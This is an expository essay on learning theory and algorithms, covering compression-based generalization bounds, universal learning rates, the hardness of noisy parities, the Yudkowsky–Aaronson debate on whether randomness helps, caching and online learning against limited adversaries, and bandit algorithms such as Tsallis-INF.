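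For models with about 20 words or word-pieces of training text per parameter, a common ratio, this takes roughly one bit per parameter. The loss on each word-piece is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Guessing evenly among 50,257 word-pieces gives a loss of 10.8. Using the simplest reading of their formula, which leaves out a term for the variability of the loss, I calculate that one bit per parameter adds about 0.64 to the training loss and four bits add about 2.0. The guarantee improves as models grow, and larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss.

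*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to the later training of language models on tasks with checkable answers. Because the original model exists before this training begins, only the change in its parameters has to be compressed.

These bounds are more useful for explanation than for prediction. The method of Qiu and colleagues requires training both models, and its guarantee is for the student, which only approximates a model trained in the usual way. Someone who has already trained a classifier can test it on new examples. With 10,000 test photographs, by the same inequality applied to a single fixed rule, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. This is also a worst-case guarantee, and it is far tighter than the one in the table.

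Sterkenburg and colleagues think the explanation itself has a gap. The older theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of rules, which VC dimension measures without reference to a language, whereas the simplicity of a single rule depends on the code used to describe it. The rules sin(αx), for example, have only one parameter but can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way. Compression bounds are tight only if rules that are short in the chosen code happen to fit the data, and calling those rules "simple" doesn't explain why they should fit. Wilson can reply that the bound holds for any code fixed in advance, so a tight bound is evidence that the code suits the data. Explaining why it does still requires facts about the data and how people produce them.

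### Fixing the distribution first

In the PAC guarantee, the adversary can pick a different distribution for each sample size, but a person who collects more data usually draws it from the same source. Bousquet and colleagues therefore fix the distribution first and then let the sample grow.

Suppose the shopper can judge every mango except those of one rare variety, which is either always good or always bad. If it makes up a share p of the market, she has to guess until she has eaten one, so her expected error after n mangoes is

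½ × p × (1 − p)ⁿ

For any fixed p, her expected error falls exponentially as n grows. With p = 1%, it is about 2 in 10 million after 1,000 mangoes. But an adversary who knows that she will eat 1,000 can set p to about 1/1,000, which makes the variety common enough to matter but rare enough that she may miss it. Her expected error is then about 1.8 in 10,000, or about 850 times higher. The worst-case curve takes the highest value among all these exponential curves at each n, so it falls only in proportion to 1/n and doesn't match the curve for any single market.

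Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes, there are only three possible rates when the distribution is fixed and some rule in the class is correct: the error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, where n is the number of training examples. "Arbitrarily slowly" means that, for any proposed rate and any learner, some distribution makes the error fall more slowly than that rate. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (January 2026), Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to noisy labels, where the learner is compared with the best rule in the class, and found four rates.

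| Class of rules | Worst-case rate, clean labels | Fixed distribution, clean labels | Fixed distribution, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite number of rules (at least three) | 1/n | Exponential | Exponential |
| "At least t", for any whole number t | 1/n | Exponential | Almost exponential |
| "At least t", for any real number t | 1/n | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
| All rules on the real line | Never approaches zero | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

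The difference between whole and real numbers comes from how long an opponent could keep the learner uncertain. Once the learner knows that 40 is above the threshold, only finitely many whole-number thresholds remain, but infinitely many real ones do, because there are always more real numbers between any two.

A class can even have an exponential rate without being PAC learnable. One example uses separate groups of items, with one item in the first group, two in the second and so on, and the class contains every rule that marks items in only one group. The VC dimension is infinite because the groups grow without limit, so an adversary can always pick a group much larger than the sample. But if the correct rule marks items in group 40, one marked example reveals the group and leaves at most 2⁴⁰ rules, and a finite set of rules can be learned at an exponential rate.

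This theory's weakness is that its constants depend on the unknown distribution. Inception with 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^52,800,000 rules, a finite number, so an exponential rate is possible. In the standard proof, the chance that some rule with an error above 1% fits all n examples is at most the number of rules times 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls below 1 only after about 3.6 billion examples. The theory explains why a real learning curve can fall much faster than the worst-case one, but someone with 50,000 photographs cannot use it to predict their curve.

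### When learning really is hard

All these bounds count examples and ignore computing time. A learner may have enough data to determine the correct rule but no practical way to find it. The standard case is learning parities with noise. Each example is a string of random bits, and its label records whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. Noise then flips a fixed share of the labels, say 10%.

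With 500 positions and no noise, slightly more than 500 examples give enough linear equations to find the secret set almost immediately. With 10% noise, roughly 1,000 examples still contain enough information, so by the standards of VC theory the problem is easy. But solving the equations means adding many of them together, and the errors accumulate. A sum of t equations is correct with probability

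½ + ½ × 0.8ᵗ

Ordinary elimination adds together around 250 equations for each position, which leaves each sum with an advantage over guessing of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Finding the answer by majority vote would take roughly 10⁴⁸ such sums.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method in 2003. It sorts examples that agree on a block of positions into the same bucket, then adds examples within each bucket to cancel the whole block. Repeating this for each block requires sums of only about √n equations, where n is now the number of positions. For 500 positions, each sum has about 22 equations, and the advantage is a manageable 0.4%. But each block has about 112 positions, so filling the buckets takes more than 10³³ examples. In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) reported in September that nobody had improved on this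 method's running time, 2^O(n/log n), in over 20 years. A 2005 variant needs far fewer examples but takes longer.

Worst-case hardness predicts real difficulty well here because there are no easy secrets. Adding the parity of a random set of positions to the labels turns any secret set into a random one, so a program that worked for 1% of secrets could be used to solve them all, as with RSA messages. A learner that has found 19 of the 20 positions in a secret set also still predicts correctly only half the time, so a learner that improves its rule in small steps gets no sign that it is close.

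Noisy parities also show that compressible data can be hard to learn. For 10,000 examples with 500 positions each, the secret set and a list of the flipped labels take about 5,200 bits, roughly half the length of the labels themselves. No known method can find this short description in a reasonable time. Goldblum and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if the patterns in real data are easy to find as well as short.

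Cryptographers rely on this hardness, and the evidence for it is that researchers have long tried and failed to find a fast algorithm. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call it a central open question whether the hardness of random instances can be based on a worst-case assumption.

Other hardness theorems are poorer forecasts. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026), Gal Vardi proved that, if plain learning with errors is hard enough, no polynomial-time learner can PAC-learn decision trees with up to N leaves on N yes-or-no variables. A decision tree checks one variable at a time and then gives a label. The result also covers rules that depend on only a few variables, when the learner doesn't know which ones. If ten variables out of 1,000 are relevant, an exhaustive search would have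 to try about 3 × 10²³ sets.

People nevertheless fit decision trees to medical and financial records every day, usually by choosing at each step the question that best separates the labels. Their success is consistent with the theorem, because its adversary can pick a distribution that hides a cryptographic problem in the examples. In ordinary records, a variable that matters usually has some visible connection with the label on its own, so the first question helps. A program trying to predict a good cipher's output has no such connection to use, because the cipher's designers worked to remove every partial pattern.

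## Does randomness help only because an adversary is assumed?

Ordinary medical records don't contain hidden ciphers, so the worst case for decision trees rarely comes up. Many results in favour of randomised methods also concern a worst case, and a sceptic may doubt that they apply to ordinary data. The sceptic may also ask how a coin flip could help solve a problem it contains no information about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) that the improvements from randomness come from the worst-case model and should disappear when nobody is working against the method.

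### Following a panel of experts

Suppose n experts predict each day whether it will rain, and we want to combine their forecasts without knowing who is best. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, has three steps:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Each day, add up the weights of the experts who predict rain and of those who predict a dry day, and go with the larger total.
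3. When the day is over, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let M be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes and m the number the best expert makes. The total weight W starts at n. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, experts with at least half the weight were wrong, and they lose half of it, so W falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, W is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. It cannot be less than the best expert's own weight, (1/2)ᵐ, so

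(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × 14 = 33.7. The algorithm therefore makes at most 33 mistakes, regardless of the weather or the number of forecasts.

The randomised version updates the weights in the same way but predicts rain with a probability equal to the rain side's share of the weight. If the experts who are wrong on day t hold a share Fₜ, the algorithm errs with probability Fₜ, so its expected number of mistakes M is the sum of these shares. Halving the wrong experts' weights multiplies W by 1 − Fₜ/2, which is at most e^(−Fₜ/2). After all the days, W is therefore at most n × e^(−M/2), and comparing this with (1/2)ᵐ gives

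M ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n

For the same 16 experts, that is 13.9 + 5.5, or about 19.4 expected mistakes.

Yudkowsky warned that a smaller upper bound does not make a method better, since someone might prove a tighter bound for the other one. But no proof could close the gap here, because an adversary can force any deterministic method to make 24 mistakes with these experts. For three days, the adversary splits the experts who have perfect records evenly and makes the method's prediction wrong, which leaves two experts without a mistake. For the next 21 days those two disagree, and the adversary again makes the method wrong every day. The two experts make 21 mistakes between them, so one of them makes at most 10.

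The gap grows with the number of mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, analysed a version that one can tune if one knows m in advance. Its expected number of mistakes is at most

m + √(m ln n) + ½ log₂ n

If the best of 16 experts makes 1,000 mistakes, this is about 1,055. An adversary could force any deterministic method to make 2,004.

### What the adversary is allowed to see

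Yudkowsky accepted the proofs but found the randomised method odd, because it sometimes predicts against the weighted majority. Suppose the weights favour rain by three to one and the true chance of rain is 75%. Following the majority is then wrong 25% of the time, while the randomised method is wrong 37.5% of the time.

Yudkowsky traced the better bound to what the adversary knows. An adversary can work out a deterministic prediction in advance and choose the weather to make it wrong, but cannot foresee a coin flip. If we gave the adversary a copy of the random bits, the predictions would be just as good, but the proof of the better bound would fail. Yudkowsky concluded that randomness doesn't improve the predictions and only stops an opponent from exploiting them. He therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, where the environment is "usually not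 an adversarial telepath", provided that some of the experts do better than chance.

We can check this prediction on any past record without flipping a coin, because both versions have the same weights. The deterministic version makes a mistake whenever Fₜ is above one half, and the randomised version makes ΣFₜ mistakes on average. Suppose the wrong experts hold 20% of the weight on nine days and 60% on the tenth. The deterministic version makes one mistake, and the randomised version averages 2.4. If the wrong experts hold 51% every day, the deterministic version makes 10 mistakes and the randomised version averages 5.1. An adversary would choose this second pattern, but it probably wouldn't occur in weather data.

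In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Richard reported a few simulations with experts whose errors were independent. The randomised version did worse on average, and both versions did far better than their bounds. He gave no figures, and voting works especially well when errors are independent. If three independent experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, while following one at random is right 70%. If all three always make the same mistakes, voting has no advantage. Real forecasters often use the same data, so the simulations probably exaggerate the benefit of voting.

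Randomness matters when a forecaster has to commit to rain or no rain, but a forecaster who can hedge also gets the better guarantee without it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the forecaster announce a number p between 0 and 1 and assign a loss of 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't, which is exactly the chance of error for someone who predicts rain with probability p. Hedging this way gives the same bound, even if the adversary sees every forecast before choosing the weather.

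Yudkowsky stated a general rule in an earlier post, *Worse Than Random* (2008), that randomness can improve a method only if some step does worse than chance, and that anyone who knows which step can usually design something better still. His example is a lock with four settings of 20 numbers each, or 160,000 combinations. Trying 0-0-0-0 forever almost certainly fails. Random guessing opens the lock after 160,000 tries on average, and going through the combinations in order takes about 80,000. He made exceptions for adversaries and for cases where using the extra knowledge would take more computing than it saved.

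### Four queries instead of 250,001

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that randomness never helps once we fix a distribution μ over the inputs. Suppose a randomised method R uses the deterministic method Mᵢ with probability qᵢ. Its average cost is

average(R, μ) = Σ qᵢ × average(Mᵢ, μ)

The convexity argument is that a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so at least one of the deterministic methods does as well as the randomized method R.

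He disputed that programmers know the distribution. He wrote that they usually have "only the foggiest idea" of a typical input and want the program to work anyway. His first example compared a method that is certain to be right with one that is only probably right. When a reader objected, he replaced it with an example in which both methods are always right.

A string has n bits, exactly n/4 of which are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to find out which half by checking as few bits as possible. Finding a single 1 gives the answer. But an adversary who knows the order in which a deterministic program checks the bits can make the first n/4 it checks all 0s. At least n/4 unchecked positions then remain in each half, so the 1s could still be in either. The program therefore needs n/4 + 1 checks in the worst case. A program that checks random positions has a 25%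 chance of finding a 1 each time, so it expects to need about four checks, whatever the string. The chance that it needs more than 100 is about one in three trillion.

For a string of a million bits, three methods compare as follows. The first two are deterministic.

| Method | Average if all strings are equally likely | Worst string, averaged over the coin flips | Worst string if the adversary also sees the coin flips |
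|---|---|---|---|
| Check the left half from its start | About 125,000 | 250,001 | 250,001 |
| Alternate between the halves, each from its start | About 3.5 | 500,001 | 500,001 |
| Check positions in random order | About 4 | About 4 | Almost 500,000 |

Someone who believes that all strings are equally likely should alternate between the halves, and loses by randomising. Someone who has no idea which strings will come should prefer the random order. If the adversary can see the coin flips, random order loses its advantage. Write r for the coin flips and z for the input. The three columns are then

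E over z of E over r, max over z of E over r, and E over r of max over z

*Can noise have power?* (Muehlhauser, 2014) reprinted the exchange between Yudkowsky and Aaronson. In a comment, a reader listed all six ways to combine a maximum or an average over inputs with a maximum or an average over coin flips. Of these, Yudkowsky cares about the average, and Aaronson cares about the worst-case expected cost.

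Yudkowsky didn't dispute Aaronson's mathematics, but he asked people to replace the phrase "in the worst case" with a description of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in the programmer's mind except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description and called his field "mathematicized paranoia", but said theorists use the adversary because they don't presume to know the distribution of inputs. He added that a program can generate its random bits after the input arrives. The bound of four queries then holds for each string separately, so the bound is useful even if no adversary exists.

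The guarantee requires the input to be unrelated to the coin flips. A reader of Muehlhauser's post recalled a rock-paper-scissors tournament for computer programs in which one entry worked out the random number generator's state and beat its next throw. If nobody chose the data in response to the program, a decent generator almost always meets this requirement.

### Bad inputs that need no malice

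Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that a deterministic program can hit its worst case without an adversary. He drew on the idea behind Li and Vitányi's theorem, that a short program's slowest input is easy to describe and so has a non-negligible chance of occurring if simple inputs are common. Dai concluded that "the environment does not need to be a malicious superintelligence" to produce a bad input before we randomise, but that it does need to be one afterwards.

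Aaronson's problem has a natural input of this kind. The string could list a year of readings from one sensor, then a year from another, with a one for each failed reading. If one sensor broke halfway through the year, the ones fill the second half of its readings. The program that alternates between the halves starts with each sensor's January readings and needs 500,001 queries, while querying in random order needs about four. But a programmer who knows how sensors fail would need only one query, to the last December reading of either sensor. Dai is right that a program can get a bad input without an adversary, and Yudkowsky is right that knowing the cause is better than randomising.

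Neither the theorem nor Dai's argument shows how common such inputs are. Another reader objected that ordinary random number generators add almost no complexity because they start from a short seed. But even a 32-bit seed can make the worst case up to four billion times less likely, which is enough for most purposes.

Steinhardt sided with Aaronson in 2014 and gave practical reasons for not assuming a distribution over inputs. One was that programmers build software from components that call one another. A component can check that its input is a list, but it cannot determine from one list which distribution it came from. If a sorting routine required randomly ordered lists, every program that called it would have to supply them, and so would every program that called those programs. A routine that works on all inputs avoids this requirement.

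He also pointed to experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a job training programme raises earnings. If they pick the trainees themselves, they may pick people who would have earned more anyway. A random draw is unrelated to ambition, health or anything else about the participants, including things nobody thought to measure. But a random draw can be worse than a deliberate choice for factors the researchers know about. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, imagines a trial with four participants, two of whom have the only trait that matters. A careful experimenter puts one of them in each group, while a random split into pairs puts both in the same group one time in three. In practice, researchers can balance the traits they know about and randomise the rest.

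Some of Steinhardt's examples involve other people. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors should start choosing at random, even if the opponent is just a somewhat better player and not a superintelligence. He also described a trade with no opponent. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting it, each side gains $50 on average. No certain sale within the buyer's budget would benefit both sides.

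Yudkowsky had already accepted that randomness is useful in games and cryptography. In reply to Steinhardt, he argued that a zero has the same effect on a computation whether it came from a coin or a formula. He asked for a case with no intelligent opponent where an ordinary pseudorandom generator (a deterministic program whose output looks random) would not be good enough. He allowed that true randomness could prevent an accidental match between two studies that used similar generators.

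This is a good argument against needing physical coin flips, and most programmers already rely on pseudorandom generators. It is a weaker answer to Steinhardt, because a programmer who uses one still isn't modelling the inputs. The generator helps because its output is unrelated to the inputs, as coin flips would be.

### P versus BPP

Randomness provably helps in Aaronson's example, which counts queries. For running time, the corresponding question is whether P equals BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program with coin flips can solve in polynomial time with at most a 1% chance of error on every input. Repeating the program and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as one likes. The two classes are equal if every problem in BPP also has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

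Randomness can help test whether an expression such as (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² always equals zero. Multiplying out a long expression can take exponential time. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cites a polynomial-time randomised test that evaluates the expression at a random point. If the expression has degree 100 and isn't always zero, picking each variable's value at random from 10,000 numbers will make it zero at most 1% of the time.

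Most researchers expect P = BPP. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that this follows if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs exponentially large circuits. One could use such a problem to build a generator that turns a very short seed into bits that work as well as coin flips. A deterministic program could then try every seed, since there would be only polynomially many, and take the majority answer.

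P versus BPP still appears to be open, but OpenAI settled the corresponding question for memory in 2026. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports a proof, released in October, that programs limited to memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can solve the same problems with or without coin flips. A Lean version followed within days, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

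Researchers also removed the randomness from two well-known algorithms in 2026. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a fast deterministic method for pairing people with acceptable partners using many processors at once, a problem open since the 1980s. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that finds the cheapest network connecting a set of points in time proportional to the number of available links. A randomised algorithm had already achieved this, but doing it deterministically had been an open problem for decades (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

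The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thought that every randomised method has a better deterministic alternative that takes more thought to find. These results fit his claim about needing more thought, but in theory the deterministic algorithms only match the randomised ones. Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he too liked removing randomness, but it was hard work and not always possible.

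A proof that P = BPP would not settle their argument, because the deterministic program could still be much slower. Both 4 queries and 250,001 queries are bounded by a polynomial in a million. The expected proof would also use a program that imitates coin flips rather than exploiting what people know about their inputs, so it would do little to support Yudkowsky's advice.

### Randomness with a known distribution and no adversary

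Icard gives an example in which randomness helps even though the agent knows the distribution and has no opponent. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The agent watches the tosses and keeps guessing which bias the coin has, but it can remember only its current guess.

The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on, which is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses. But even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses the rule is hardly better than chance. A randomised agent also switches to 90% after a tail, but each head then gives it about a 3% chance of returning to 99%. In the long run it is right about 77% of the time.

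The convexity argument doesn't apply here because it depends on the agent having a deterministic method it could use instead. Every deterministic rule with two memory states ends up near 50%, and so does picking one of these rules at random at the start. The randomised agent flips a new coin after each head, and an agent that can remember only its guess cannot imitate this deterministically.

More memory would also solve the problem. An agent that returns to its first guess after ten heads in a row is right about 78% of the time without any randomness. It needs 11 memory states instead of two, or between three and four bits instead of one. A pseudorandom generator typically has to store 32 bits or more, so randomness saves memory here only if it comes from outside the agent. Icard assumes a source of randomness that takes up none of the agent's memory, which may be reasonable for an animal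 with noisy nerves but not for a small computer program.

Randomizing can also save very little. In another of his examples, a driver with no memory meets 35 stop signs. Running a sign carries a 10% chance of a ticket that costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in wear. Always stopping costs 28.1, while running each sign with a 10% chance costs 27.4 on average. A driver who could keep count would do best by running exactly three signs, at an average cost of 27.1.

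Randomness helps much more with large streams of data. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate there this year but cannot store a list of names. The owner can use a random function that gives each name a fixed number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change that number. With 10,000 different customers it will be around 1/10,000, so its inverse is a rough estimate of how many there were. Using several such functions makes the estimate more reliable. Icard cites a proof that no deterministic method with so little memory gives even an approximately correct answer for every possible stream.

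### How much is it worth knowing about the input?

Yudkowsky and Aaronson mostly disagree about what to assume about the input, and each is right under his own assumption. Their remaining dispute is empirical. Yudkowsky wrote that an environment too structured for us to treat as random probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting, though he said he expected this on theoretical grounds, not from career experience. Aaronson replied that knowing the distribution was a big assumption, "an enormous 'once'".

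Sorting is evidence for both of them. Random pivots protect Quicksort from sorted lists with almost no extra computation, and the programmer doesn't need to know why sorted lists are common. Timsort is deterministic, takes advantage of the order in real lists, and also has a good worst case. But Peters had typical lists to study, and the effort was worthwhile because millions of programs use the routine. Icard's other reason for randomising applies to people who lack such data or the time to collect it. He argues that when we cannot think any further, we should take the option that looks best, even if it involves a coin flip. For example, someone writing a program for a single job can shuffle the input with one line of code.

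## What changes when the adversary is made weaker?

Shuffling the input stops the adversary from foreseeing what a program will do. Its other powers matter most in online problems, where the algorithm must commit to each decision before it sees the next input. An unrestricted adversary can watch every decision and then choose the input that makes it look worst. In several standard problems this makes all methods look equally bad, but a modest limit on the adversary is enough to separate good methods from poor ones.

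### Caching

If a cache holds k blocks, an adversary with only k + 1 different blocks can always request one that is missing. Every deterministic rule then misses every time, so the worst case cannot separate good rules from bad ones.

Averaging over all request sequences doesn't show which rule is better either. If there are 20,000 blocks and each is equally likely to come next, a full cache of 10,000 has a 50% chance of containing the next one, whichever blocks it has discarded. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018) cites a proof that, for any two rules that discard blocks only when they must, the same number of sequences of a given length produce a given number of misses. As in Wolpert's theorem about learning, a uniform average assumes away the patterns that a good rule uses.

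Albers and colleagues kept the worst case but limited how quickly the adversary can bring in new blocks. Let f(n) be the largest number of distinct blocks allowed in any n consecutive requests, and let f⁻¹(k + 1) be the shortest run that can contain k + 1 distinct blocks. If f levels off in a regular way, the lowest miss rate that any deterministic rule can guarantee is

α = (k − 1) / (f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2)

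With no limit, f(n) = n and α is 1, or 100%. If f(n) is √n rounded up, then f⁻¹(k + 1) = k² + 1 and α = 1/(k + 1). For a cache of 10,000 pages, α is about 0.01%, well below the 1% Roughgarden quotes for this case.

The limit works by forcing the adversary to repeat requests. With k = 3 and the square-root limit, the adversary can request the missing block three times in a row, then the newly missing block five times, and then start again. Only the first request in each group misses, so two of every eight requests miss, which matches α = 1/4.

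Discarding the least recently used block achieves this rate. Under that rule, a block leaves the cache only after the program has requested k other blocks since last using it. Any k − 1 consecutive misses, together with the request just before them and the next miss, therefore involve at least k + 1 distinct blocks. Without those two extra requests, the stretch must last at least f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2 requests. The proof fails for first-in, first-out, which can discard a block the program has just used if that block has been in the cache longest. For some choices of f, its worst miss rate is higher than α.

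An engineer can measure f from a record of past requests, which is much easier than estimating the probability of every possible sequence. The bound still assumes the worst sequence that f allows, so the actual miss rate may be lower.

### A threshold that is easy or impossible to learn

Online learning shows an even larger gap. Suppose the shopper from the earlier example judges mangoes only by softness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every mango at or above some unknown softness is overripe. She predicts whether each mango is overripe, then finds out if she was right. The VC dimension of these threshold rules is 1, because no threshold can label a softer mango "fine" and a firmer one "overripe".

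If the mangoes come independently from one distribution, she can predict "overripe" only when a mango is at least as soft as the firmest overripe one so far. She then makes a mistake only if the new mango is itself the firmest overripe one so far. For the t-th mango the chance of this is at most 1/t, so her expected number of mistakes after T mangoes is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

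After a million mangoes she has made about 14 mistakes.

An adversary who picks each mango can make her wrong every time. The first mango has softness 1/2, and whatever she predicts, the adversary declares the opposite. If the mango is declared fine, the threshold must be higher, so the next one has softness 3/4. If it is declared overripe, the next has softness 1/4. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds but never empties it, so after a million mangoes she has made a million mistakes and some threshold still fits every answer. Predicting at random only halves her expected number of mistakes, because the adversary can choose the answers by coin flips.

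The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner while some rule in the class remains perfectly correct. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, note that this dimension is infinite for thresholds and that classes where it is finite are "somewhat contrived".

The bisecting adversary depends on unlimited precision. If the softness scale has 1,000 levels, only 1,001 thresholds are possible. A shopper who always chooses the answer that fits most of the remaining thresholds rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so she makes at most nine. To force 100 mistakes, the adversary would need about 10³⁰ levels, or softness measured to 30 decimal places. The impossibility theorem is correct, but its examples require finer measurements than any kitchen scale or sensor could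 make.

### An adversary who cannot aim precisely

Smoothed online learning turns this observation into a general model, by the same idea that researchers used for the simplex method. In each round the adversary picks a distribution instead of a single example, and chance draws the example from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, which means that

probability of any region ≤ (region's share of the whole space) / σ

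When σ = 1, the examples are uniformly random. When σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate them in any 1% of the space but not in a smaller region, and as σ approaches zero, it regains full control. In the mango example with σ = 0.01, once 20 halvings have narrowed the range of possible thresholds to about a millionth of the scale, the adversary can place an example in that range at most about once in 10,000 rounds.

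Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that for any class of rules some algorithm has an expected regret of at most about

√( T d ln(T / (dσ)) ) + d ln(T / (dσ))

where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension and σ is the smoothness. Regret here is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. The bound omits constants and some logarithmic factors, and it allows the adversary to choose the labels freely, so even the best rule may make many mistakes.

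For thresholds with T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.01, the formula gives about 4,300, or 0.4% of rounds. For random data, the corresponding figure, √(Td), is 1,000. Making σ 10,000 times smaller, which lets the adversary aim more precisely, raises the 4,300 only to about 5,300 because σ appears inside a logarithm. The equivalent formula for an unrestricted adversary replaces d with the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds, so it gives no guarantee.

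The difficult part of the proof is that the adversary can adapt to everything that has happened so far. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by hiding the adversary's examples among uniformly random ones. For example, the method could draw 2,000 uniform points in each round and accept each with a probability proportional to how much the adversary favours that spot. The first accepted point then has exactly the distribution the adversary wanted. With σ = 0.01, the chance of accepting none of the 2,000 is about two in a billion, so over a million rounds the method almost certainly never fails. The adversary's examples can then crowd into a small region only if the uniform points do too, which is very unlikely.

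This theorem establishes how many mistakes are necessary but doesn't provide a fast algorithm. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) points out that the first algorithms to reach such bounds were computationally inefficient, and develops efficient ones for a narrower type of rule.

Smoothness is also the wrong limit to put on the adversary in some problems. Suppose an experimenter assigns each arriving patient to one of two groups and wants the groups balanced on n traits. Each patient is described by a list of n numbers, which the experimenter adds to a running total for one group and subtracts for the other. An adversary can always send a patient whose list is at right angles to the total. If each list has length 1, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the total rises by 1 whichever group the experimenter picks. After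 10,000 patients with four traits, at least one trait is out of balance by 50 or more.

Haghtalab and colleagues showed that the imbalance grows only like the square of a logarithm if the distributions are smooth and spread equally in all directions. Without equal spread, an adversary with a small enough σ can still force the imbalance to grow like √(T/n). It can use a thin slice of lists nearly at right angles to the total, which can satisfy the smoothness condition and do almost as much damage.

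Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which limits on the adversary make learning possible. In their model the adversary must pick each distribution from a fixed set, which could contain anything from a single distribution to all of them. Whether the learner can succeed depends on how much probability these distributions can put on regions where two rules disagree. For thresholds, such a region is the stretch of the scale between two possible thresholds. If the adversary can keep putting at least 5% of the probability on ever narrower stretches, the learner keeps making mistakes. She can learn if, for every percentage above zero, the adversary can keep this up for only a fixed number of steps.

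This condition suits real data better than smoothness. If a tenth of all mangoes score exactly 0.5 because of rounding, their distribution is not σ-smooth for any σ under the uniform definition. Yet the repeated value does no harm once the learner has seen its label. Blanchard and Kpotufe also found that linear rules can be learned against an adversary that adapts whenever they can be learned against one that fixes all the distributions in advance. One algorithm learns these rules whenever learning is possible, and it doesn't need the adversary's limits as input.

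### Insurance for repeated choices

In the problems so far, the learner finds out the right answer after each round. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. For example, a website might have ten headlines for an article and show one to each visitor. It learns whether that visitor clicked, but not whether they would have clicked on a different headline.

In the random setting, each option i has a fixed average loss, which exceeds the best option's average by a gap Δᵢ. In the adversarial setting, the losses can follow any pattern. With K options and T rounds, the best achievable regret grows as follows, ignoring constants:

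- random: Σ (ln T) / Δᵢ, summed over the options that are not best
- adversarial: √(KT)

For years, researchers had good algorithms for each setting, but a user had to know which one applied. One early attempt at a combination started by assuming random losses and switched permanently to an adversarial method if the data looked suspicious. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found a simpler algorithm that needs no switch. In each round it does the following:

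1. It keeps an estimate Lᵢ of each option's total loss so far.
2. It chooses option i with probability wᵢ = 4 / (η(Lᵢ − x))², where η = 2/√t in round t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. It divides the loss it sees by the probability of the choice it made, and adds the result to that option's total. A loss of 0.5 on an option with a 10% chance counts as 5, which is right on average because the algorithm sees it only one time in ten.

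A rough calculation shows why this works in the random setting. After t rounds, a worse option's total exceeds the best option's by about Δt, so the formula gives it a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Each such choice adds a loss of Δ relative to the best option, so the expected added loss is about 1/(Δt) in round t, and summing over T rounds gives about (ln T)/Δ. If an adversary keeps the totals close together, the same formula spreads the choices more evenly, and the algorithm doesn't need to detect the adversary.

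The table shows the guarantees for the version of Tsallis-INF with the best constants, with ten options, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best. In the middle row, an adversary controls the losses in 5,000 rounds, and the losses in the other rounds are random.

| Setting | Regret bound, 1 million rounds | Regret bound, 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,400 | 7,100 |
| Random with 5,000 corrupted rounds | 7,700 | 14,000 |
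| Adversarial | 7,700 | 65,000 |

Choosing at random would lose 90,000 in the first million rounds, so all the bounds in that column are useful. Over 100 million rounds, the algorithm does far better if the losses are random, even though it isn't given that information.

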